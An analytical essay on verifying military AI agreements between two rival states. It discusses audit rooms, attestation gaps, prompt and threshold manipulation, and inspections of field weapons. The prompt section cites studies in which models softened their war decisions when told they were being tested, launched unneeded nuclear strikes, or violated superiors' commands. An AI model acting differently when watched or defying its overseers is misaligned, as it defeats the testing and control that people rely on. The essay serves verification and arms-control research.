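2. **The tap hashes the traffic.** It is a fixed circuit, ideally without any software, and it can't interpret the data. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry stolen secrets.
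3. **The hashes leave by optical fibre.** A splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives A a copy of everything the tap sends. A recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap isn't sending anything else.
4. **A's relay cleans the signal.** It turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes anything hidden in the light's colour or timing. Another splitter lets B's equipment confirm that the relay hasn't changed the hashes.
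5. **A keeps the original data**, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
6. **B chooses hashes at random** and sends its choice over a one-way link. One end has only a laser and the other only a light sensor, so no reply can travel back.
7. **A takes the matching data to an audit room** inside its own facility. The room holds at least three sets of computers, which come from different supply chains. A trusts one set, B trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
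8. **Each set works separately.** It checks the data against the hashes, reruns the model and tests whether the result complies with the agreement.
9. **The verdict leaves only if all the sets agree.** Both sides see exactly what goes out.

Requiring a match protects both states. If B tried to use its computers to smuggle out part of A's model, their output would differ from that of A's computers and would never leave the room. If A's computers approved a false record, their output would not match that of B's computers.

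Large models need fast chips, which even their owner may be unable to protect from tampering. Cankaya therefore uses a small, simple computer to control each fast chip. The simple computer sends the chip the model's inputs but not the output that A recorded, then compares the chip's output with A's record itself. A sabotaged chip would lack the information needed to produce a false answer that matches the record.

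If A can't produce data that match a chosen hash, it fails the audit. If the rerun gives a different output, A may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the sets of computers disagree. A compromised computer could be programmed to cause disagreements and leak one bit each time, so A and B would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

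Cankaya aims for the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet built a fixed-circuit version of the filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and the draft leaves open how to install the taps securely and power them. Harack and colleagues estimate that separate verification devices might take as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test a similar device, a secure processor that could be added to existing AI chips.

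### Trusting glass instead of chips

The design avoids the need to build electronics that both sides trust, which the warhead inspectors failed to do. Cankaya argues that researchers should give this task much lower priority. One reason is that a saboteur at the factory can secretly alter a chip's dopants. Another is that even a tap needs a complex signal processor to turn light into bits, and securing that part's supply chain takes years, even if only one state has to trust it.

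Each state can instead use chips that it trusts and let the other compare the results. Both sides then need to trust only the parts that direct the light, which they can check with a microscope or by taking samples to a laboratory.

This argument is convincing for large AI models but weaker for A's gate, whose four inputs are simple enough for a 1970s processor. The idea of two processors that must both approve a launch would fit here, with each state supplying one and splitters feeding both the same sensor signals. Few defence ministries would agree to this, because B's computer would be helping A shoot and B's computer could also block A's launch.

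Comparing results also reveals nothing about machines outside the enclosure, which for A's air defence is the problem of sole control. When the draft appeared online, a reader objected that the two sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips, because a government and its companies could build data centres without the verifier's knowledge. The reply accepted this, describing hidden data centres as a very important problem outside the scope of the design, and suggested that the solutions were more political than technical.

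### Inspectors at the factory gate

A simplified account of Cankaya's design calls it the "Glass Perimeter", after the glass fibre at the boundary, where both states can see everything that crosses. Here the tap hashes one answer at a time instead of arbitrary slices of traffic. This makes the audits easier to follow but would require a more sophisticated tap that is harder to trust. A's and B's computers both rerun the chosen cases, and a neutral computer or a team of human inspectors is brought in if there is a dispute.

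The account compares this boundary with the gates of two missile plants. From 1988, the INF Treaty let American inspectors live beside the plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and use X-rays to check containers large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk for about two decades, later under the START treaty. They only had to check what left the plant, so they didn't need to see how the Soviet Union designed or assembled its missiles.

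This is a good precedent for two rivals accepting permanent inspectors at sensitive sites, but it is a poor guide to how well gate monitoring would work for software. A missile is too big to leave the plant unnoticed, while a new program for A's batteries could leave on a memory card.

The missile inspections also allowed much more warning than is possible with software. If Moscow had expelled the inspectors, it would still have needed months to build enough missiles to change the military balance, and Washington could have used those months to respond. But if A already has a one-sensor program ready, it can load that program in minutes.

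### Air defence from a neutral country

Suppose A moves the computers that approve launches to a data centre 2,000 kilometres away. Distance alone wouldn't rule this out. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a question and its answer would take 0.02 seconds. In that time, a missile flying at a kilometre per second moves 20 metres. Even a link through a high-orbit satellite would take only about half a second.

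The connection would be a much greater weakness. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and an attacker could choose when to cause a failure. A would have to decide in advance what its batteries do when the connection fails.

- **They hold fire.** B can then disarm A's air defence by cutting cables or jamming signals.
- **They switch to local control.** A can then escape the two-sensor rule by cutting its own cables.

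A's officers would insist on local control if the connection to the neutral computers failed. If B also monitored the connection, it would know that those computers were no longer in charge. But it wouldn't know whether a storm, a saboteur or A's president had caused the failure, and it might have only minutes to find out.

The site's other protections would also cause problems. The right to wipe the computers is sensible in a building that only checks old records, because the two states would lose only a few audits if either used it. If the building ran A's air defence, B could wipe the computers just before an attack. Taking that right away from B wouldn't remove the danger, because bombs or sabotage could also disable the computers. One building at a known location is much easier to disable than a hundred batteries with their own computers.

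The neutral host would also gain power over A. It could cut the electricity, delay spare parts or seize the site. Harack and colleagues compare such sites to embassies, which foreign guards can protect in normal times but the host country can still take by force. They argue that a centre used only for checking gives its host little, if any, leverage, especially if there are several centres in different countries. This doesn't apply to a centre that runs air defence, because even a short interruption could be fatal. Using several centres would reduce any one host's power over A, but each would be another place from which A's data could leak.

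A leak could also expose a great deal of data, because the centre would need live radar and infrared readings, or at least the detectors' conclusions. If A sent the raw readings, anyone who broke into the system could learn what A's sensors can see at that moment. If A sent only "confirmed" or "not confirmed", the neutral computers would have no way to check it, and A could evade the two-sensor rule by sending a false confirmation.

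It is hard to imagine a state with serious enemies accepting any of this for its air defence.

### Guards who can be sent home

Joint guarding would keep the gate computers at the batteries, where they could work without a long-distance connection. A and B could put each computer in a room with two locks, so that A's technicians could enter only when B's guards were present. Between visits, the guards would watch the door, the cables and the power supply.

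Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. With two posts at each of 100 batteries, B would have to station around 1,000 guards inside A's air defence. The guards would know where every battery was, and many batteries rely on moving and hiding to survive. A would also worry that the guards might sabotage the computers just before an attack.

Harack and colleagues suggest that both states inspect the computers that run the military AI and seal them, along with sensors, inside a standard shipping container. A would then take the container to a secret location. The sensors would keep reporting through A's network that nobody had opened it. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed number of seconds, A would have to bring the container back for inspection.

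They call the idea highly speculative, partly because the sensors could reveal the containers' locations. B could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, see when each container registered it and calculate where the containers were. Shielding and less precise sensors would help. Repairs would be awkward, since every broken part might mean a trip back to the inspection site. In wartime, B's own jamming could interrupt the reports, and A would be very unlikely to send a working air-defence computer away for inspection during an attack.

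Guards on site have a similar weakness. A can expel them when war breaks out, or move them away and say it is for their safety. Their departure would clearly warn B that the pledge might no longer hold, but B needs time to act on the warning. If A's technicians need 30 minutes to replace the gates and B needs six hours to put its missiles back on alert, the warning comes five and a half hours too late.

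The audit room gives A far less to fear, because nothing in it controls the interceptors. But Cankaya assumes a cheater who wants to stay hidden. Random checks deter such a cheater because a single discovery could ruin years of deception. This describes A quite well in peacetime, but once A has decided to go to war, it may not care what an audit finds the following week.

Hidden communication with the enclosed servers is a further difficulty. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit this communication to less than a few kilobits per second, but much harder to eliminate it. That limit should make large-scale secret AI work impractical, but one bit is enough to make a hidden program start ignoring the infrared sensor.

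### Military functions that could bear the arrangement

Neutral hosting or joint guarding is suitable for AI systems that can stop for a day without leaving a country defenceless. That excludes air defence, missile warning and the command of nuclear forces, but the two states could still learn something useful about each other's military AI from several other functions.

**Testing before release** is a good candidate for a shared facility, where A could run B's 10,000-scenario test on its own secret model. Simulated inputs would reveal less about A's radar than live ones. A would still have to bring in the model, so it would probably prefer an audit room on its own territory to a building abroad.

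**Training large models** resembles missile production more closely than air defence does. It takes weeks, so if A expelled the inspectors, B would have some time to respond before a new model was ready. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could develop AI in large centres with known locations and use hidden containers to house the computers they need for fighting. A state that broke the agreement would put its future development at risk, but its rival would have less reason to strike first, because some of the hidden computers would probably survive.

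**Spare gate computers** would be well suited to storage under joint guard. A few depots would need far fewer of B's guards than 100 batteries would, and the guards wouldn't learn where the batteries were. A could withdraw a spare whenever a computer in use failed, and B would record which spare left. A could seize the whole stock in wartime, but B would already have inspected those computers.

**Investigating incidents** may be the easiest place to start. The rerun B would want after losing an airliner could take place in an audit room that released only whether the disclosed program had ordered the launch. It could take days without weakening A's defences. A would have a reason to take part if it was innocent, and B could learn something from a refusal too. The rerun would need genuine records, so the taps would have to be in place at the batteries before an incident.

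## What can the operator change through inputs and settings while the model stays the same?

Suppose all of B's checks succeed. A's servers run the disclosed build, the attestation reports are genuine, and B's reruns give the recorded outputs. A can still get a different decision from the same model by giving it false information about what is in the sky or a different instruction. A can do this in four ways.

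- **Sensor and intelligence data.** A's intelligence staff enter one of B's airliners as a bomber in disguise.
- **Prompts and rules of engagement.** A adds a line to the model's standing instructions saying that war has begun.
- **Configuration and thresholds.** A lowers the probability at which the model's output counts as a recommendation to fire from 90% to 40%.
- **The software that acts on the output.** The model answers "hold", and the launch program goes ahead anyway.

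The hash of the weights stays the same in all four cases, so B needs separate evidence for the fifth link in the chain of claims, that the inputs and settings match what A declared.

### How far a sentence can shift a model

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how much such changes affect language models in simulated crises.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values of five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model rated every scenario ten times, then ten more times with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

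In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a board game in which a nuclear launch against a defenceless opponent guaranteed victory. In one version, the player was already winning and did not need to launch. Touchent varied the prompt's language and the language in which the model had to reason, and ran each combination 30 times.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight nations in a 14-day wargame. They changed its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and separately added a short instruction to think about de-escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, some with a deadline and some without.

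*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. It also tested the three smallest models with their weights rounded to fewer bits.

| Experiment | Change | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | The sentence about testing | Willingness to start a war, average of 20 models | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| Touchent | An instruction to reason in English | Launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 when already winning | 40% | 93% |
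| Touchent | "Japanese" instead of "English" in that instruction | The same | 93% | 37% |
| Elbaum and Panter | Temperature of 0.01 instead of 1 | Average escalation score | 6.37 | 3.33 |
| Elbaum and Panter | The de-escalation instruction | Average escalation score | 6.37 | 2.76 |
| Payne | A deadline | GPT-5.2's median peak escalation, on a scale up to 1,000 | 175 | 900 |
| Li and colleagues | 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with the laws of war | 31% | 7.5% |

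Some of these changes look harmless. An official comparing two versions of A's prompt would probably not object to an added instruction to reason in English, but that instruction more than doubled the launch rate. The change to 4-bit weights could also go unnoticed, because software can round the weights as it loads them, which leaves the stored file and its hash unchanged.

Elbaum and Panter present their results as encouraging, because anyone can make a model less aggressive by changing a setting or adding fewer than 50 words. But A could delete those words just as easily.

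The deadline result suggests that A might not have to change the prompt, because a false intelligence report that B will attack by midnight could be enough. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

In Chupilkin's study, all 20 models became less willing to start a war when told that they were being tested. The chance of success had the largest effect on the score in 17 models when they weren't told this, but in only eight when they were. In the other 12, civilian victims then had the largest effect, mainly because the chance of success counted for less. If A ran B's 10,000 scenarios with a prompt that mentioned an inspection, B would learn little from the number of launches about how the same model behaves in service. B should insist that the test use the batteries'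 prompt, word for word.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts. In the escalation scenarios, they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was an option. This raised the share of answers that chose nuclear threats or nuclear use by at most 8.3 percentage points, and five of the models showed no significant change. Changing the country that the model advised had a larger effect, with a share of 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea.

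In the geopolitical scenarios of *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models usually took more risks when a situation was described in terms of losses, but they escalated only once in over 700 decisions. Five of Touchent's nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

The size of the effect therefore depends on the model and the wording, and B can't tell which sentences matter without testing them. Watching A's decisions wouldn't help much either. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. B couldn't tell from a single surprising decision whether the cause was a new instruction or chance.

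These games were stylised, and none involved air defence. A small detector network takes no written instructions, so A has no prompt to change. The gate also limits the damage A can do by changing the large model's prompt. A can still change the gate's settings and the sensor data.

### Settings that the measurement leaves out

Attestation can cover settings as well as code, but only if the designers include them. Gloria Z defines measurement completeness as the requirement that the launch measurement cover every component that influences the model's behaviour. Gloria Z considers gaps in coverage perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, since exploiting a gap doesn't require breaking a hash function.

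WhatsApp's Private Processing had such gaps before its launch. Trail of Bits put 12 weeks of work into auditing the system in 2025 and found 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). Two of the issues concerned data that the measurement left out (Trail of Bits, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

- The system loaded configuration files after the chip had taken the measurement. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, could have used them to make the system load malicious code, and the attestation would still have passed.
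- The measurement didn't cover the tables that tell the operating system what hardware is present. A malicious host could have listed a fake device and used it to read protected memory.

Meta fixed both. It restricted the characters that the configuration values may contain and blocked settings known to be dangerous. It also wrote a custom bootloader that checks the hardware tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons.

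The first fix would not be enough for B. It keeps out malicious code, but it would accept a firing threshold of either 0.4 or 0.9, because both contain only permitted characters. Trail of Bits' general rule is that a system should either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially hostile. B should apply that rule to every number that can affect a launch.

Meta has since extended its checks to prompts. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, with entries for the system's prompts and integrity-check thresholds. Each attestation includes proof that the log contains the prompts in use. A second audit, by NCC Group (2025), covered these proofs. The text of the prompts stays private, so a user can confirm that Meta logged a prompt but can't read it.

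The same arrangement would show B that A's prompt hadn't changed since a certain date, but it wouldn't rule out a crisis clause that had been there from the start. To check for one, B would have to read the prompt, or send someone it trusts to read it in an audit room. Even an acceptable prompt wouldn't guarantee acceptable behaviour. In the simulations in *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), AI agents sometimes violated their instructions and their superiors' commands.

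Settings are easier to control than prompts. According to Gloria Z, the company Tinfoil puts a reference to its configuration file in the measured start-up command, and the first program to run enforces the file's requirements. A could make its gate even simpler by writing every threshold into the source code and providing no settings file. Changing a threshold would then require a new build with a different hash.

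Some values have to change while the system runs, though. Suppose A's prompt includes the line "At alert level 2, one sensor is enough". The prompt passes every check because it never changes, but A's commanders enter the alert level as the system runs. The alert level is therefore an input, like a radar reading, and no measurement taken at start-up can cover it.

### Signed sensor data

A could give each sensor its own signing key. Each sensor would sign every reading together with the time and a running number, and the gate would reject any reading that was unsigned, old or repeated. A's technicians could then not feed one radar's readings into both channels, because the radar couldn't sign as the infrared satellite. A would want this protection anyway, since it would also stop B's hackers from inserting false readings between the sensor and the gate.

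Signing inputs is much weaker protection against A itself. A's laboratory could extract a sensor's key, as it could a processor's, or A could leave the sensor intact and show it an artificial target. The signature would be valid in both cases. Similarly, an officer's signature on an intelligence report would not guarantee that the report is true.

B could ask to inspect and seal the ground radars. A satellite is harder to inspect, but A can't easily open it once it is in orbit. If B had inspected the satellite before launch and its signing unit accepted no software updates, B could trust its signatures more than those of a radar in A's hands. A would probably refuse the inspection, because B would learn how good the satellite's sensors are.

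### Records that A cannot rewrite

The cryptographic commitment that B's reruns depend on should also cover the prompt, the settings, the alert level and every order sent to the launchers.

If A sends B only one hash at the end of each day, A may have hours after a shooting to invent sensor readings that would justify it. If A instead sent a hash every second, it would have to produce any false readings before or during the incident, when it has much less time to make them consistent. At 32 bytes each, these hashes would add up to less than three megabytes a day.

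A log gives B a fixed account of the readings that A can't change when new evidence appears, but it doesn't make the readings true. If A feeds the gate a false infrared confirmation, the log preserves it, and B's rerun produces the same order to fire.

### Comparing the records with what B saw

B may have that evidence. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that there are no comparable methods for AI systems. A's sensor records are a partial exception, because they describe aircraft and missiles that B can often observe for itself.

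B knows where its own patrols flew, so it could choose some of those flights, ask A to open the records for the same minutes, and compare the recorded positions with its own. Satellite launches offer another test, since A's infrared satellite should record those within its view. But the launch schedule is published, so A could make sure the genuine feed was running at those times. Flights that B didn't announce are therefore a better test.

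The comparison can also expose launch software that ignores the model. B's sensors may pick up an interceptor's heat and radar track. If B detects a launch and A's committed records contain no order to fire, something other than the disclosed procedure launched the interceptor. Identifying it is part of the separate problem of undeclared systems.

Of the four remedies, this is the only one that can catch a false picture when A owns all the sensors that feed the network. It works because the evidence comes from B. It has three weaknesses:

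- **B can check only what it saw.** A can guess which events those are and falsify others.
- **The comparison reveals A's abilities.** Even a yes-or-no answer from an audit room tells B whether A's radar detected a particular aircraft. B could fly its stealthiest aircraft past the radar and ask about them afterwards.
- **A false reading doesn't prove deceit.** If A shoots down an airliner and the records show an infrared missile warning, B knows that the warning was false. A can blame a faulty satellite and may be right, as the false alarm that Petrov faced in 1983 shows.

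A pattern of errors would be more convincing than a single case. If A's satellite made errors only when A had a reason to shoot, B could reasonably stop believing they were accidental.

### Who may change the settings in a war

Suppose war breaks out and B jams A's infrared satellite in the first hour. The two-sensor rule now blocks every launch, and A's cities have no air defence. A's commanders must be able to switch to a different second sensor, or to the radar alone, within minutes. But if they can do that secretly, they can also drop the rule the night before a surprise attack, so A's pledge gives B little assurance.

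If B again needs six hours to put its missiles back on alert, A and B could choose among these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Cost to A | Risk to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can change the settings** | A can't adapt to a lost sensor | None from the settings |
| **Changes take effect six hours after notice** | A fights for six hours under the old rule | Little, if the notice arrives |
| **Changes take effect at once and B learns immediately** | B finds out that A has lost a sensor or is preparing for war | Up to six hours unprepared |
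| **Changes take effect at once and B learns later** | Almost none | B may learn after the attack |

The choice is between the two middle arrangements, because no government would accept the first for a system that protects its cities, and the last gives B little more assurance than A's word.

A controls the communication lines, so it could block an immediate warning to B. The gate could instead send B a signed message every minute confirming that the two-sensor rule is in force. Loosening the rule would stop the messages. A could still loosen it without B's consent, but couldn't hide the change unless it could forge the gate's signature. As with the reports from sealed containers, B would have to decide in advance how long a gap in the messages it would tolerate.

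A could reduce the risk further by disclosing its wartime settings in peacetime. The gate might have three settings, requiring two different kinds of sensor, two radars at different sites, or one radar alone. Commanders could switch to a stricter setting immediately, but switching to a looser one would stop the messages. If the messages stopped, B would know that, at worst, the gate now required only one radar.

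B would still be unprepared for up to six hours. To avoid this, A would have to accept a waiting period for the single-radar setting, or B would have to keep enough missiles on alert to cover those hours.

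## How could weapons in the field and on isolated networks be checked?

A gate that sends B a signed message every minute needs a working line to B, and so does a server that answers B's challenges. Many military computers have no such line, often because they are air-gapped, meaning that no cable or radio link connects them to an outside network. Some weapons also carry their own decision-making software. Suppose each of A's 500 interceptors has a small computer that steers it after launch and breaks off the attack if its infrared camera shows an airliner. B then has 500 more computers to check, and A moves them around.

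The usual exchange, in which B sends a random number and the machine signs it together with its measurement, works badly here. A radio reply can reveal where a launcher is. In a war, units keep radio silence just when B most wants an answer. Receiving B's number is also risky, because a program on the weapon has to read data from an enemy, and a flaw in that program could let B's hackers in. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, also point out that measuring memory on demand interrupts a device's main job, which matters if that job is urgent.

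Harack and colleagues consider AI-enabled weapons the hardest case for verification, and most of their reasons apply to the interceptors. Nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an adversary counter it. The owner can change the software after an inspection. An enemy may capture the weapon, so the model on board needs protection from theft, and that protection also makes the model harder to inspect. Checking whether a weapon's use complied with the rules may require human assessors, who would learn about the owner's operations.

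### Carrying the question in by hand

An inspector can carry the messages instead of a cable. B's inspector brings a new random number on paper, one of A's soldiers types it in, and the computer displays its signed report as a square barcode. A report of about a kilobyte fits in one barcode. A prints the barcode, checks that the page contains nothing else, and lets the inspector take the page home.

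The evidence is a few hours or days old when B's experts check it, and it covers only the moment of the visit. If inspectors come every 90 days and announce their visits, A can run a different program for most of the time between them. The inspectors also learn where the battery is.

B could instead leave a stack of sealed envelopes, each with a random number for a particular date. But if A opened them early, it could load the disclosed program, collect a year's worth of valid reports in an afternoon and then load a different program.

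Harack and colleagues discuss a stricter version, the offline licence. A chip would run at full capacity only while it held a signed licence. To renew the licence, the chip would have to answer a new challenge, so A couldn't collect renewals in advance. A late request could trigger an inspection. This might suit a computer used for planning or training, but on an air-defence weapon it would let B disarm A by delaying a courier. Chips also fail often enough that a missed renewal would prove little.

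### Reports that wait for collection

Carpent and colleagues separate the measuring from the asking. Their method, ERASMUS, works as follows.

1. At scheduled times, protected code on the device hashes the device's memory.
2. It authenticates the hash and the time with a secret key that no other program can read.
3. It stores the result in ordinary memory.
4. The verifier collects the results whenever it can and checks them all.

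A hostile program can delete or alter the stored results, but it can't forge replacements, so the damage shows at the next collection. The device also needs a clock that software can't change. Otherwise the program could delete an incriminating result, turn the clock back and let the device produce a clean result for the same time.

With one measurement an hour and a collection every 90 days, B would get 2,160 results from each computer, or about 156 kilobytes at 72 bytes each. The newest would be half an hour old on average, and the oldest 90 days. If A loaded another program on the first day and left it there, the computer would record the change within an hour, but B wouldn't see it for almost three months.

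If A reverses a change before the next measurement, the measurements won't show it. If A knows that the device measures itself on the hour, A can run another program for 50 minutes and then restore the disclosed one. Carpent and colleagues suggest measuring at irregular intervals. If the device picked a random moment in each hour, it would have a one-in-six chance of catching a ten-minute swap.

In the basic design, the device and the verifier share the secret key. That would be a poor choice for two rivals, because B could forge results that incriminated A. Digital signatures would avoid this but would require more computing. Neither version protects the key or the clock from an attack in A's laboratory.

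*Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues, 2022) uses signed timestamps from a trusted source instead of a random number from the verifier. *RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz, 2023) lists another way to show that evidence is fresh, which is to use an identifier for each period of time. For example, B or a neutral state could broadcast a new random number every hour. A's weapons would only have to receive it, which doesn't reveal their position.

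A report that contains Tuesday's number can't date from before Tuesday, but A could have produced it months later with a stolen key. To rule this out, A's headquarters would have to send B a hash of the reports soon after the weapons made them. A separate hash for each weapon would reveal to B how many weapons A had. Harack and colleagues suggest sending the hashes in daily or weekly bundles and combining them in a Merkle tree, which hides the number of weapons. If A's laboratory extracted a key in June, it couldn't rewrite the reports from May, because B would already have their hashes. Fuchs and colleagues call this property forward authenticity.

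One-way reporting is moving toward becoming an internet standard. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026) defines it alongside the usual exchange and a continuous stream of reports. The draft was in its working group's last call in October 2026.

### A security chip in every interceptor

Stored reports need a chip in the weapon that can measure the software and sign the result. Harack and colleagues describe how such a chip could also protect A's model. Both states would watch as technicians loaded the approved model in a joint facility. The weapon would encrypt the model with a key that exists only inside the weapon, and both states would record a fingerprint of the encrypted model. B could later check the fingerprint without being able to read the model. Harack and colleagues don't know of any hardware that does this. They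 think it might take several years to develop and call its feasibility very uncertain.

The evidence would be as old as the last reading of the chip, which could be minutes old at an inspection or years old for an interceptor in storage. Between readings, A could extract the key and imitate the chip, as it could with a server's processor.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, mention the simpler approach of putting the code that must not change into read-only memory or building it into a special-purpose chip. A would then have to replace a part to change the program. That takes longer than loading a file, and it can leave scratches, new solder or a broken seal for an inspector to find.

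### Drones that check their neighbours

Checking a thousand drones one at a time would be slow. In collective attestation, the verifier sends a request to one drone, which passes it to its neighbours, and so on. Each drone checks the ones below it and sends back a combined result. If every drone passes the request to two others, ten levels are enough to reach a thousand. According to *SEDAT* (2021), the first such protocol, SEDA, could assess a million devices in seconds.

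Faster checks give less detail. A result such as "998 of 1,000 passed" is short but doesn't identify the two failures. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) compares protocols by their accuracy, how detailed their results are and how closely the reports coincide in time. If the reports don't coincide, A could load the disclosed program onto one half of a swarm while the other half reports.

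Movement is another difficulty because, as Carpent and colleagues point out, the earlier protocols need the network to stay almost unchanged until every device has finished its calculation. Stored measurements help because the drones only have to send results they already have. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) lists newer protocols, such as PADS, designed for swarms whose connections keep changing.

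These protocols help a commander find out whether an enemy has hacked some of the drones, but they help B much less because A owns all of them. One drone's check of another adds nothing if A has altered both, so each drone still needs a chip that B trusts. A's commander would get the results within seconds, but B would probably get them only after the mission, and A could have loaded new software by then.

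### Thirty interceptors out of 500

B could also ask to see the weapons themselves. To keep their locations secret, A would bring them to B.

1. Inspectors give each of the 500 interceptors a tag that is hard to copy or move.
2. Every three months, A and B together draw 30 tag numbers at random.
3. A has three days to bring those interceptors to a neutral site.
4. Technicians from both states examine them together.

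The last step follows Harack and colleagues, who propose a shared facility so that neither side examines a device alone.

Suppose A has altered ten of the interceptors. The chance that the first of these escapes the draw is 470/500, because 470 interceptors stay behind. If it does, the chance for the second is 469/499, and so on. The chance that all ten escape is

(470/500) × (469/499) × ... × (461/491) ≈ 0.54

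B therefore has a 46% chance of drawing at least one. To reach 95% in a single draw, B would have to call in 129 interceptors, more than a quarter of A's stock. Repeated small draws are easier for A to tolerate.

| Altered interceptors out of 500 | Chance of drawing at least one, first draw | After five draws |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6% | 27% |
| **5** | 27% | 79% |
| **10** | 46% | 96% |
| **50** | 96% | Almost 100% |

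Five draws take a year if the first is on day one. The figures also assume that A brings every interceptor drawn, but some will really have broken down, and A may have fired others in training. If A could excuse one interceptor per draw, and excused an altered one whenever it could, B's chance of seeing an altered one in the first draw would fall from 46% to 12%.

The three days' notice is a bigger problem because, if A has changed only the software, it can restore the disclosed program in minutes and deliver a clean interceptor. The call-in works well for finding alterations that A can't undo in three days, such as a replaced chip under a broken seal. To detect a software change, B also needs the stored measurements, which would show what the interceptor was running before the draw.

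When the inspectors open an interceptor, they see the current state of its hardware. That evidence can go out of date once the interceptor leaves the site, because A could alter the hardware on the way home. The chance that the next draw includes the same interceptor is only 6%. During a war, A would send few interceptors for inspection, if any.

### Inspecting only the part that fires

Full inspection of a weapon would reveal too much, so Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification: Mechanisms to Ensure AI Arms Control Compliance*, proposes inspecting only part of it. The report, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concerns rules on what AI may control, such as a ban on letting AI decide to use force. Mittelsteadt divides a weapon into "quarantine zones", which stay secret, and "verification zones", which inspectors may examine. Inspectors assume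 that a quarantine zone contains AI and trace every command that can reach the firing circuit. If any of those commands can come from a quarantine zone, they treat the circuit as AI-controlled.

Commands enter a verification zone through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. For example, it might accept coordinates from a navigation AI but not an order to fire. A's gate is such a checkpoint, and the interceptor could have a similar one between its steering computer and its warhead. Mittelsteadt expects many current weapons to be too interconnected to divide this way, so states would have to design the zones into new weapons.

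Inspectors could also look for AI chips. A firing circuit with no AI chip and no link to one probably isn't under AI control. Mittelsteadt calls this a blunt test, suitable for a first look, because ordinary processors can run AI too. B would learn very little from it about detectors with only a few thousand weights.

The CSET report suggests that inspectors could keep a hash of the code they inspected, and that between inspections a device on the weapon could occasionally hash the code again and broadcast the result. That broadcast would have the same drawbacks as any other radio message from a hidden weapon.

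The other idea is a sensor for Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic signals that electronics give off as they run code. The sensor would learn the weapon's normal pattern and report anything unfamiliar, without reading the code. In research funded by the US defence agency DARPA, a similar method detected injected malware more than 99% of the time. Mittelsteadt warns that ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers also change the signals. An air-defence battery sits next to a powerful radar, which could cause the same problem. A program that checks one sensor twice might also give off much the same signals as one that checks two sensors, so I doubt that this method would protect the two-sensor rule.

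### Opening the record of an attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, take the view that nobody can prove a weapon lacks a hidden autonomous mode, so they propose checking each attack afterwards to show that a human ordered it.

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander.
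2. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box" on the console stores a hash of the record and the exact time. Its hardware and software are open to everyone.
3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly download the hashes. The state keeps the records.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record and checks it against the hash.

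The order has to come before the shot. If the weapon's box shows a launch at 12:00:05 and the console's box shows the order at 12:00:09, a human didn't cause the launch.

An interceptor destroys itself and any box inside it. *Verification Is Possible: Checking Compliance With an Autonomous Weapon Ban* (Altmann, 2024) therefore proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station compute both hashes. The organisation would choose which attacks to check at random or in response to signs of cheating, such as reactions too fast for a human. States would open the records after some months, probably not much more than a year.

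The scheme needs little new technology, because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. A's record should also include the gate's inputs and output, which B would need for a rerun. Gubrud and Altmann would allow automatic missile defence where humans are too slow, but would still require these records.

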